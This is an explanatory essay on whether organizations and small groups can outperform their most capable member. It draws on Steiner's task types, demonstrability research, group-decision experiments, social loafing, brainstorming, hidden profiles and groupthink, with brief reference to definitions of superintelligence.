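# Whether organizations can be more intelligent than their most capable members

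## What would it mean for an organization to be more intelligent than its best member?

An organization, such as a firm, ministry, army or research laboratory, is a group of people who divide work under common rules or leadership. Psychologists have compared the performance of groups with that of individuals since the 1890s, and AI researchers have recently begun to measure machines against large organizations. Everyday observation suggests that an organization can be either more or less intelligent than its individual members. An aircraft manufacturer designs an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. But its board may then commit to building the wrong airliner, even though many employees can see at the time that it is a mistake.

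Both things can be true of one company, because "more intelligent" has a definite meaning only when we specify a task, a way of scoring the result, and somebody to compare the company with.

### Intelligence and power

Intelligence here means skill at finding good means to ends, and power means the resources for carrying out those means, such as money, labour and legal authority. Organizations have so much more power than individuals that observers easily mistake the results of that power for the results of intelligence. A government can build a motorway that its chief engineer could not build alone because it has the legal right to take the land and the money to pay the labourers, not because it is more intelligent. A fairer test would compare the government's plan with the one its chief engineer would make if given the same budget and authority.

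Size, revenue and long survival are therefore weak evidence of intelligence. They are still some evidence, because a rich firm can hire clever people and may have made its money through a clever plan.

An organization may exceed its best member at one task and fall short at the next, so any overall verdict also depends on which tasks count and for how much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, uses the Legg-Hutter score as its reference point. This score defines general intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody could calculate it for a real company, but the idea of a weighted average across tasks is still useful for comparing an organization with its best member.

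### Standards of comparison

The least demanding standard is weak synergy, which means the group does better than its average member. Strong synergy means the group does better than its best member, the person who would score highest on the task working alone. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014) measures weak synergy as the group's score minus the mean of the members' scores, and strong synergy as the group's score minus the best member's score. Suppose three people score 40, 60 and 80 alone, and 70 when they work together. Their weak synergy is plus 10 and their strong synergy is minus 10.

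Groups do not always meet even the lower standard. In the first experiment of that study, each group received a rule for reaching decisions, either to collaborate or to find its best member and follow that person. Some groups received the rule as a direct instruction and others through an analogy. Only the groups given the analogy scored above their average member.

The meaning of "strong synergy" varies a little between fields. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, counts a team as showing strong synergy if it matches its best individual, which is a slightly easier test than the one psychologists use. The result can also depend on what is measured. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues found that groups were about as fast as the fastest individual, but speed is only one of several things an employer might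 care about.

A group can also be compared with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately, whose results the experimenter combines afterwards. This is a harder standard than the best member because it includes the benefit of several independent attempts. If three people each have a 50% chance of solving a puzzle and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If the same three people work together and solve such puzzles 70% of the time, they do better than any of them would alone but worse than the nominal group.

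After the nominal group, the next standard of comparison is the best individual anywhere. A provincial hospital's diagnostic committee may outperform every doctor in the building and still do worse than one specialist in the capital. This is the standard for judging whether an organization can do what no human being could. Genewein and colleagues include it in their definition of artificial superintelligence, which must surpass the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the optimal size. This definition leaves open the possibility that the optimal size is one on some tasks.

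Any comparison with an individual also has to specify the individual's tools and time. An engineer can do more with a company's manuals and software than with a pencil, and more in forty years than in a month. Because people become more capable as their technology improves, Genewein and colleagues compare machines with tens of thousands of expert-level humans who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Studies of organizations seldom specify tools and time so explicitly. The claim that no engineer could design an airliner alone may mean that no engineer could understand the whole design, or only that the work would take longer than a lifetime.

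### Steiner's account of group productivity

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the most influential account of why the answer differs from task to task, first in an article of 1966 and then in his book *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). Its core is one equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is the best result the members could reach with their knowledge, skills and tools, given what the task demands. Process loss is the gap between that result and their actual result. The members of a rowing crew may each be strong enough to win but still lose because they pull at different times.

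An experimenter estimates the potential by measuring people separately and then combining their results on paper. The method of combining them depends on the task, and Steiner sorted tasks by which method applies.

In an **additive** task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Tug of war is a physical example and brainstorming is a mental one, since what counts is the number of different ideas. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which applies Steiner's types to AI agents, writes the result as Y = Σyᵢ, where yᵢ is member i's contribution, or as the union of the members' lists, where duplicates count once. Almost any group beats its best member on such a task, so strong synergy here proves very little. A harder test is whether the group beats a nominal group. In an invented example from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance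 and Leadership*, individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg, so the groups outpull the average individual by 5 kg but fall 295 kg short of their potential. Similarly, in brainstorming experiments, groups that talk together hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups do.

In a **disjunctive** task, the group has to settle on one of the answers its members propose, as a pub quiz team does with every question. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) gives the commercial example of a company looking for a product that fits its market. The group's potential is the best answer any member came up with. If each of n members independently has a chance p of finding the solution, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance rises quickly at first as members are added, then flattens. With p at 50%, a third member adds 12.5 percentage points, while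 a twenty-first adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

On disjunctive tasks, a group can fairly easily beat its average member but has difficulty beating its best. If luck plays no part and the same person would always give the best answer, the group's potential equals that person's score, and even a group that makes no mistakes can only match it. Strong synergy then requires process gains, which arise when working together improves the members' own contributions. For instance, one member's half-right idea might prompt a colleague to a solution that neither would have reached alone. Steiner's equation omits these gains, and J. Richard Hackman and Charles Morris added a term for them in 1975. Whether a group can recognize the right answer on hearing it (the answer's demonstrability) also affects how close the group comes to its potential.

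A **conjunctive** task needs every member to succeed. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest, and the party reaches the summit only if everyone gets past the overhang. The group's potential is its weakest member's performance, so it can't match even its average member unless it finds a process gain or a way to divide the work. Larger groups do worse. If each climber independently has a 90% chance of getting past the overhang, a pair succeeds 81% of the time and a party of ten only 35%.

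Dividing the work changes these results considerably. Steiner called a task divisible when members can take different parts of it, and unitary when they must all do the same thing. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that a roped party can send its best climbers ahead to fix ropes and then help the others up, which raises the party's potential above the level of its weakest climber. Designing an airliner is conjunctive at the top level, since one faulty part can ground the aircraft, but it is also highly divisible, and different specialists design the wing and the landing gear. No engineer is the best at every part, so the whole staff's potential is far above any individual's.

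The decision about which airliner to build can't be divided in this way. Staff can share out the market research and the cost estimates, but the company adopts one plan, which can be no better than the best one proposed and can easily be worse. Such decisions are usually also what Steiner called discretionary, meaning that the group chooses its own rule for combining opinions, such as a vote, an average or the chief executive's word. The company in the opening example therefore faces two kinds of task, and Steiner's account would roughly predict its very different results.

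One can reasonably object to measuring a group against its potential productivity, which assumes that somebody combines the members' contributions perfectly. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck acknowledge a debate about whether this standard is too high and therefore unfair to groups. The problem grows with the size of the organization. If 1,000 employees each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. Similarly, when a disaster happens, somebody in a large firm will nearly always have predicted it. Unless there was some way to tell beforehand that this person was worth listening to, the correct prediction doesn't show that the firm ignored its best member.

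### Throughput and depth of insight

"Capable" can refer to throughput, the amount of cognitive work done in a given time, or to depth of insight, the difficulty of the hardest problem that can be solved. A coffee company that runs thousands of shops at once has enormous throughput, though none of its decisions need to be difficult. A mathematician who spends seven years on one proof has great depth of insight but very little throughput.

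Adding people raises throughput most easily when the work splits into pieces that can be done at the same time. It helps much less with a serial task, where each step must wait for the one before. Suppose there are 300 calculations that take an hour each. If they are independent, 100 people finish in three hours. If each needs the previous result, 100 people take 300 hours, the same as one person. A single worker who thinks ten times faster takes 30 hours in either case.

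Throughput can sometimes substitute for depth, and the formula for disjunctive tasks shows when. If each person has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 people working separately have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 people have a chance of about 1%. If the problem is beyond all of them, adding more people like them doesn't help. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein developed but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Nobody can run that experiment, but the claim implies that the average physicist had an extremely small chance of solving the problem and that it could not be broken into pieces of ordinary difficulty. Researchers can at least look for evidence of both conditions in other problems.

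### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew related distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014). His general definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. He described three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance is vastly superior across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be faster than a human.

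Organizations resemble the collective form, whose strength is work that divides into parallel parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, finds the collective form at a disadvantage to the speed form. A group needs a task that can be divided, spends effort on communication, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as a fast mind could. Someone ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide counts a group's mixture of knowledge and approaches as an advantage, but adds that one fast mind might also try different approaches in turn.

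The guide also notes that organizations think slowly. When someone steals chewing gum from a store in the American retail chain Target, an employee may react at once, but the chain as a whole contributes only the procedures and incentives that its managers worked out over the preceding months or years. Those may well be better than anything the employee could have devised on the spot, but they don't help with a kind of theft that nobody anticipated.

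Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes even large firms that exist today. It requires a system to vastly outperform all the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, including existing organizations, so a current firm would have to outperform itself. Bostrom allows that present-day humanity might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene. The exclusion follows from where he set the threshold, and we can't infer from it how firms compare with the people who work in them.

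## When do small groups match or beat their best member?

Small groups are the easiest kind of organization to test, because an experimenter can score people working alone and then groups on the same task. Groups in these experiments usually beat their average member. How they compare with their best member varies much more, and a good part of the variation comes from demonstrability, or how easily a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right.

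### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed in 1986 that an answer is demonstrable under four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or the vocabulary of a language.
2. The problem contains enough information for a solution within that system.
3. Members who don't have the answer know the system well enough to recognize it when somebody proposes it.
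4. The member who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is correct.

The following puzzle meets all four conditions. A farmer's chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, and a group has to work out how many rabbits there are. Most people can't see the answer immediately, but once a member says "four", the others can check that four rabbits and six chickens have 28 legs.

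A group choosing a colour for an office lobby has no agreed system for working out the best one, and a colleague with excellent taste can only say that green looks better. The group will probably choose whatever most members, or the most senior one, like.

Many decisions in organizations fall between these cases. A forecast of next year's sales will turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody can prove today which it will be. Demonstrability also depends on who is in the group. Other physicists may accept a physicist's correct derivation immediately, but a board of directors might be unable to tell it from a mistaken one.

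### How many members need to be right

The harder it is to demonstrate that an answer is correct, the more members have to find it before the group adopts it. In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon published a simple model of the most favourable case, in which a group solves a problem whenever at least one member could solve it alone. Psychologists later called this rule "truth wins".

Suppose five people each solve 30% of problems, independently of one another. The chance that all five fail on a given problem is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so a group that needs only one correct member solves 83%. If a correct member needs the support of a second correct member, the group also fails when exactly one person finds the answer. The chance of that is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 36%, so the group solves 47%. If it needs a majority of three, it solves only 16%.

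On a set of 100 problems, each of the group's five members would solve about 30 alone, and the top scorer would reach about 35 by luck. The group solves 83 if one correct member is enough and 47 if it needs two, so it beats its best member by a wide margin in both cases. But it never solves a problem that all its members would have failed. Its lead comes entirely from different members solving different problems.

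Under majority rule, the same five people do worse than their average member, and adding members lowers the group's score. One person solves 30% of the problems, a group of three solves 22% and a group of five solves 16%. *The more the merrier?*, a study of nominal groups working on strategic and combinatorial problems, likewise concludes that large groups may be a poor choice when a problem is complex and its answer is hard to demonstrate.

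The model assumes that members succeed or fail independently. In practice, people tend to find the same problems hard, which reduces the benefit of adding members. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance on the other half. The individual average is still 30%, but a truth-wins group of five would solve 49% of the problems instead of 83%.

### The dispute over classroom teams

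This arithmetic underlies a dispute about student teams. In 1989 Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported on 222 teams in university courses. Students took tests on the course material individually and then retook them as a team, and 97% of the teams scored higher than their best member. Few laboratory groups had done so. Michaelsen and his colleagues thought that laboratory studies had underestimated groups by using strangers and artificial problems, whereas their teams had worked together for months on tests that counted towards a grade.

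Tindale and Larson objected in 1992 that the teams might have done nothing unusual. On a three-question test, Ann might get the first and second right, Ben the second and third, and Carla the first and third. Each scores two out of three, but a majority vote on each question gives the team a perfect score. The team beats its best member even though two members already knew each answer, and it needs no skill at working together beyond counting votes. To find out whether teamwork added anything, a researcher would have to look for questions that the team got right and every member had gotten wrong.

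Tindale and Larson seem to be right about what a total score can prove, but the teams still scored higher. An employer who needs correct answers to a wide range of questions should probably ask the team, whichever explanation is true. However, the teams got a second look at questions that all their members had already attempted, an advantage such an employer might not offer.

### Beating every member on a single problem

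Better evidence for gains from teamwork itself comes from the letters-to-numbers task, which Laughlin, Bonner and Miner introduced in 2002. The experimenter secretly matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, the solvers propose an equation such as A + B = ? and hear the answer in letters, such as F. They then guess the value of one letter, such as A = 1, and hear whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

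The task is highly demonstrable, since everyone knows arithmetic and can follow a colleague's reasoning. It also leaves room for ingenuity. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so solvers who ask for the sum of all ten letters learn from the two-letter reply which letters stand for 4 and 5. Adding only two letters usually reveals much less.

Laughlin, Bonner and Miner found that groups needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. In a follow-up experiment, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), individuals and groups of two to five people each solved two problems. Groups of three, four and five again needed fewer trials than the best of as many individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. They also beat the pairs but did not differ from one another. The paper concludes that three people are necessary and sufficient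 to beat the best individual on such problems, which implies that pairs could only match the better of two individuals.

In a smaller replication, *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) gave one letters-to-numbers problem to 90 students, of whom 30 worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in threes. They allowed ten trials and counted anyone who hadn't finished by then as needing 11. The groups of three took 6.7 trials on average, against 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs took 8.87, the same as the better of two individuals. Wiley and Jensen picked the best individuals by their results on this same problem, so the 8.5 average reflects some good luck as well as skill, which makes it harder for a group to beat.

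The groups of three apparently gained by checking one another and by choosing better equations. Of the people working alone, 60% proposed an equation that only repeated or rearranged an earlier one, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On a typical trial, groups of three got enough information to identify 1.64 letters, compared with 1.18 for the best individuals. Groups of three also seemed to benefit from having just one member with good mathematical skills, while pairs seemed to need two, but this is based on only four groups of three and nine pairs.

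A group can also beat its best member when a problem has many small parts. Science News' *Groups recall travel details better than loners* describes an experiment by the biologist Ralf Kurvers and his colleagues, in which 167 German students listened to simulated airport and railway announcements with typically poor sound. Each student heard one announcement alone and another in a group of seven or eight. The groups made fewer errors and included more information than any individual. If one listener catches the flight number and another the gate, the group can write down a sentence that nobody heard in full. This follows the logic of Lorge and Solomon's model, applied to the parts of one problem, and doesn't require anyone's thinking to improve.

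### When members can only partly prove their case

Groups lose some of this advantage when the right answer is harder to prove. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four and sets of four individuals to infer a rule from evidence. The groups were as good as the best individual at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule. A natural explanation is that a single counterexample shows a rule is wrong, whereas several rules may fit all the evidence so far, so a member who has the right one can't prove it.

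Survival exercises are a similar case. In the second experiment of *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Experts have agreed on a correct ranking, but students can only argue for theirs, not prove it. Across 79 groups, strong synergy (the difference between a group's score and its best member's) averaged 0.01 points, so groups matched their best members almost exactly on average. Individual groups varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly ten points.

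Some of the variation may come from how the groups reached their decisions. Groups that learned through an analogy to look for their best member beat that member by about three points, while groups that chose their own method scored one to two and a half points below theirs. But the overall difference between the conditions wasn't quite statistically significant, so it's uncertain whether looking for the best member helps.

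### Does a more complex task favour the group?

Letters-to-numbers experiments count trials, so a group can discuss each move at length without penalty. Almaatouq and colleagues also measured time. Their participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and constraints ruled out some assignments, such as putting two particular students together. The easier problems included one with six students, four rooms and two constraints, and the harder ones went up to 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The experiment compared 196 groups of three with 234 people who worked alone. Group members could discuss the problem by text chat and move different students at the same time.

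The best member in this study was the person with the best results in an earlier round of similar problems. This is closer to how a manager would choose somebody for a job than picking the winner afterwards, and it gives less weight to luck. Even so, the groups' solutions scored slightly lower than those of the highest-scoring individual at every level of complexity. The groups scored higher than a randomly chosen person.

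The results differ for efficiency, which the study defines as the score divided by the time taken. Groups were considerably less efficient than the best individuals on simple problems, but more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the most complex ones. Groups spent extra time both in exploring after they had already found their best solution and in agreeing to submit. This extra time stayed roughly constant as the problems became harder, while the time groups saved in finding a good solution grew, which may explain why their relative efficiency improved.

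Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. This accounts for part of their lower scores. But the best solutions groups found were also no better than those of the top individuals, even though groups tried more solutions and a wider variety of them. Efficiency here is measured in elapsed time, and a group of three uses three people's time in each minute. The result is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs a decent plan quickly and has staff to spare.

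*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Its 85 participants, most of them students, worked on the room problem either alone or in groups of three over video calls. On simple problems, groups earned 100% of the available points and individuals earned 94%. On harder problems, groups earned 90% and individuals again earned 94%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

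This is fairly weak evidence against the earlier result. The study had only seven groups at each level of complexity, its analysis treated the three members of a group as separate observations, and its harder problems were much easier than the hardest ones in the earlier study. One member also shared a screen for the whole group, which probably made it hard to divide the work. If that is why the groups struggled, the benefit of collaboration on complex problems may depend on whether members can work on different parts at once.

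### Pairs who share their confidence

When nobody can prove an answer, members can still say how sure they are. Bahrami and colleagues studied this in a 2010 *Science* article. Two people watched two brief displays, one after the other, and each judged which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer.

Each person has a sensitivity, s, which describes how reliably they detect small differences in contrast. The article's model assumes that each member's confidence equals the strength of the evidence they perceived divided by the size of their own typical error, and that the pair goes with whoever is more confident. This is equivalent to adding up the two members' signals, with evidence for one display counting as positive and evidence for the other as negative. The sensitivities add, but so does the random noise in the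 two signals. The sum of two independent noises of equal size is √2 times as large as one of them, so the model predicts

pair sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Let s₁ be the sensitivity of the more sensitive member and s₂ that of the other. The pair beats its better member if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, which means the weaker member needs more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. Two equally sensitive people do 41% better together than either alone. If the weaker member is half as sensitive as the stronger, the pair does 6% better than the stronger member alone, and if the weaker member is only a fifth as sensitive, the pair does 15% worse.

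The experiments broadly matched these predictions. Pairs with similar sensitivity beat their better member if they could talk, but pairs with very different sensitivity did worse than their better member because they gave too much weight to the weaker member's confidence. If a pair knew how reliable each person was and weighted their opinions correctly, its sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.

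Pairs may not need to talk to get this benefit. Stephan Lewandowsky explains in the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* that an experimenter can get the same gain on this kind of task by taking the more confident person's answer, even if the two never meet. He contrasts this with a study by Allison Brennan and Jim Enns, in which pairs of friends searched a picture of more than 80 objects for certain targets. The pairs were faster than two independent searchers combined would be expected to be, and closer friends gained more. So interaction seems to help on at least some tasks, although a gain in search speed doesn't necessarily carry over to judgement.

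### Twenty tasks in one experiment

Most of these studies use a single task, so a researcher could reach almost any conclusion about groups by choosing the right task. To avoid this problem, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, ran 20 tasks under the same conditions. They recruited 1,231 people, who worked alone, in threes or in sixes, and set each task at three levels of complexity. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%. Depending on the task, the groups did anywhere from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

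Before the experiment, raters scored each task on many features, several of which came from Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, such as whether others would recognize a correct answer once somebody explained it. A statistical model then used these features to predict where groups would do well, and demonstrable correctness was the most useful predictor. Groups had one of their largest advantages in solving anagrams and one of their smallest in moral reasoning. They also beat the best individual at constructing words from given letters but not at writing advertisements, although both tasks require creativity. Anyone can check whether a word exists, but even experts struggle to predict which headline people will click on.

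Creativity was the second most useful feature, and it also favoured groups. In one task, people thought of ways to sort foods into categories, and groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Because these ideas add up, that is still well short of what three or six people could produce if each matched the best individual.

Complexity was a less reliable guide. Groups' advantage over an average individual again grew with complexity on the room problem, but it shrank with complexity on a game of Whac-a-Mole. Groups also did not beat the best individual at judging the direction of moving dots, a perceptual task fairly similar to the one Bahrami's pairs performed.

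After training on 15 of the tasks, the model predicted the results of the other five fairly well. Predictions based on a traditional classification of tasks into types were no better for those five than predictions that ignored the task. This makes it less likely that demonstrability matters only for a few popular laboratory puzzles. But Hu and colleagues didn't vary demonstrability within a task while holding everything else constant, so a related feature could explain part of the effect. All 20 tasks were also short and needed little training, unlike most work that firms give to teams of specialists.

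## Why do most groups fall short of their best member?

In 1982 the psychologist Gayle Hill reviewed several decades of experiments comparing groups with individuals. Groups usually beat the average individual but often did worse than the most competent one. Hill concluded that the evidence supported Steiner's idea of process loss, although she also found signs of process gains.

When a group does worse than its best member, that member had a better answer or could have produced one. Psychologists have traced this shortfall to several causes and have studied most of them in separate lines of experiments.

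### Members try less hard

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. According to figures he published in 1913, each member of a pair pulled with 93% of the force of a person working alone, and each member of a group of eight with 49%. So eight people together pulled about as hard as four people pulling separately. These figures don't show whether people in groups tried less hard or pulled at different moments.

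In 1974, Alan Ingham and his colleagues separated the effects of lost effort and poor coordination. They put a blindfolded participant at the front of a rope, with assistants behind who only pretended to pull. Nobody else was pulling, so poor coordination could not reduce the participant's force. Participants who believed that several others were pulling still used only about 85% of their solo force. In real groups of six, they used 78%. Lost effort therefore seems to explain about two-thirds of the drop in real groups.

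In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins found the same effect when people shouted, and called it social loafing. Students in real groups of six each made 36% as much noise as they did alone. When they only believed that five others were shouting with them, they made 74% as much. Poor coordination therefore reduced the noise more than lost effort did.

People can also put less effort into mental work. In *Free-Riding and Performance in Collaborative and Non-Collaborative Groups*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) gave students a task similar to choosing an insurance policy. Each option covered certain bead colours, and the student earned $20 if a randomly drawn bead was one of those colours. The best option covered the most beads, but finding it took a lot of adding up.

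Students working alone chose the best option in 72% of tasks, compared with 67% for students in groups of three. Group members decided separately, without talking, and one member's decision, drawn at random, set everyone's pay. On the more complex tasks the gap was much wider, with 65% for students working alone and 47% for those in groups. The students who had scored highest on a short reasoning test cut their effort the most, which makes it especially hard for a group to match its best member.

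However, in Besedeš's study, groups of three that could talk and had to agree on one answer were right 87% of the time, about as often as their best member would have been alone. *Are groups more or less than the sum of their members?* (Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs, 2015) argues that loafing and several other failures occur when individuals blend into the group, and diminish when each person has a distinct role or is accountable for their own work. But the groups that talked in Besedeš's study shared one answer and one payment, so individual accountability can't be the only remedy.

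### Members have to wait their turn

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, in which people work alone and their ideas are pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all of which used pairs, found no difference. These results contradict the claim by Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized brainstorming, that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

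Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone: members loaf, they fear criticism, or they lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. To test loafing, they asked 48 German schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. They told some boys that each person's ideas would be assessed separately, and others that only the pooled ideas of four people would be assessed. Individual assessment raised output, but most of the gap between real groups and boys working alone remained. Four boys working alone produced a combined 84 ideas with individual assessment and 65 without it, while real groups of four produced 32 and 24.

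People working alone also had fewer ideas when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. But a further experiment gave little evidence that this fear of criticism explained why groups did worse than individuals.

To test the last explanation, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Some had to wait for the lights to go off before speaking, and others could ignore them.

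| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, can hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, can't hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but no need to wait | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by more than half, even for people who had nothing to listen to. With only three groups in each condition, the differences among the waiting conditions mean little, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is too large to plausibly be chance. The face-to-face groups did not run out of time, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interrupts the thinking that would have led to the next one.

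These experiments didn't compare groups with their best member. Four people working alone produced 106 different ideas, or about 27 each, so a face-to-face group with 56 ideas probably still produced more than any of its members would have alone. Waiting therefore explains why groups waste much of their potential on an additive task, but not why they choose worse answers than their best member.

### Members don't pool what they know

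A group can choose badly even when its members try hard and have plenty of time to speak. In a hidden profile, the best option becomes clear only when the group combines facts that different members hold. In an example from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), three people have to choose between options A and B. Seven facts (a1 to a7) favour A, four (b1 to b4) favour B, and all are equally important.

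| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Second member | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Third member | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

All three arrive in favour of B, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong option. They could discover their mistake by telling one another everything they know, but a normal discussion covers only some of the facts. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average, the group will hear about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. The group would lean towards B even if its members had no wish to defend their first opinions, and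 Stasser and Titus argue that people usually do defend them.

In one experiment, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and each of the others had four. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad points. These groups still had all the information between them, but only 18% chose A. Before they talked, 23% of their members had preferred A, so discussion didn't help. The seven of these groups that chose A each had at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

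In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* summarizes their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups talked longer, but a larger share of what they discussed was information everyone already had.

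In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the inferior option most of the time when members had the same goals and could earn money for a good decision. This suggests that the problem isn't just students caring too little about imaginary candidates to share what they know. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave the problem to real board members, who seemed unaware that their decisions were biased.

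Some of what looks like a failure of groups is probably a failure of individuals to revise their first impressions. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information about job applicants and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. People whose first information had pointed to the wrong applicant hardly ever changed to the right one, even though they had no group to hold them back.

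A group with a hidden profile falls short of what its members could have worked out together. Saying that it falls short of its best member is slightly misleading, because nobody in the example above had good reason to choose A on their own. Missing what the members could have worked out together is also a more serious failure for an organization that created a committee specifically to combine their knowledge.

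### Members don't know whom to follow

On other problems, one member has the best answer, and the group could match that person by adopting it. Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger studied this strategy in the early 1980s with a survival exercise set on the Moon. The groups did no better than their best members, which suggested that a group might do as well by picking its best member and letting that person decide.

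But the group has to identify its best member correctly. Suppose four members would score 80, 60, 60 and 40 alone. If the group follows a random member, it will score 60 on average. If it finds the best member half the time and otherwise follows one of the others at random, it will average about 67, which closes only a third of the gap between the average member and the best. Groups often have little evidence of skill except how confident or talkative somebody is, and neither is reliable.

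Telling a group who its best member is can lead it to give that member's proposals more weight. Bonner, Baumann and Dalal found this in 2002 when they had groups of three play the code-breaking game Mastermind and told some groups which member was best at it.

A group may not need to know who its best member is when its members can check the answers. Nobody told the talking groups in Besedeš's experiment who their best member was, but they did as well as that person, perhaps because anyone could add up the beads again.

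Groups can also beat their average member without identifying the expert. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt propose in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* that members become more accurate individually as they work together. If so, a good group estimate doesn't prove that the group knew whom to trust.

### Members keep their doubts to themselves

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically. His best-known case was the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which failed within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, had opposed the plan in writing but later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a group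 was cohesive, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who made his preference clear.

Later authors have applied the theory to many other decisions. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, for example, applies it to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But suppressed doubts are easy to find after a disaster, and successful decisions may involve just as many. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that much of the research relies on ratings made afterwards, which may reflect the raters' own theories about what makes groups succeed.

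Laboratory tests have supported only parts of Janis's theory. Groups with directive leaders tend to discuss fewer options, but experimenters haven't consistently found that cohesive groups make worse decisions, although cohesion was central to his explanation. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using newly declassified records and argued that Janis had exaggerated the role of group dynamics and underestimated Kennedy's political calculations.

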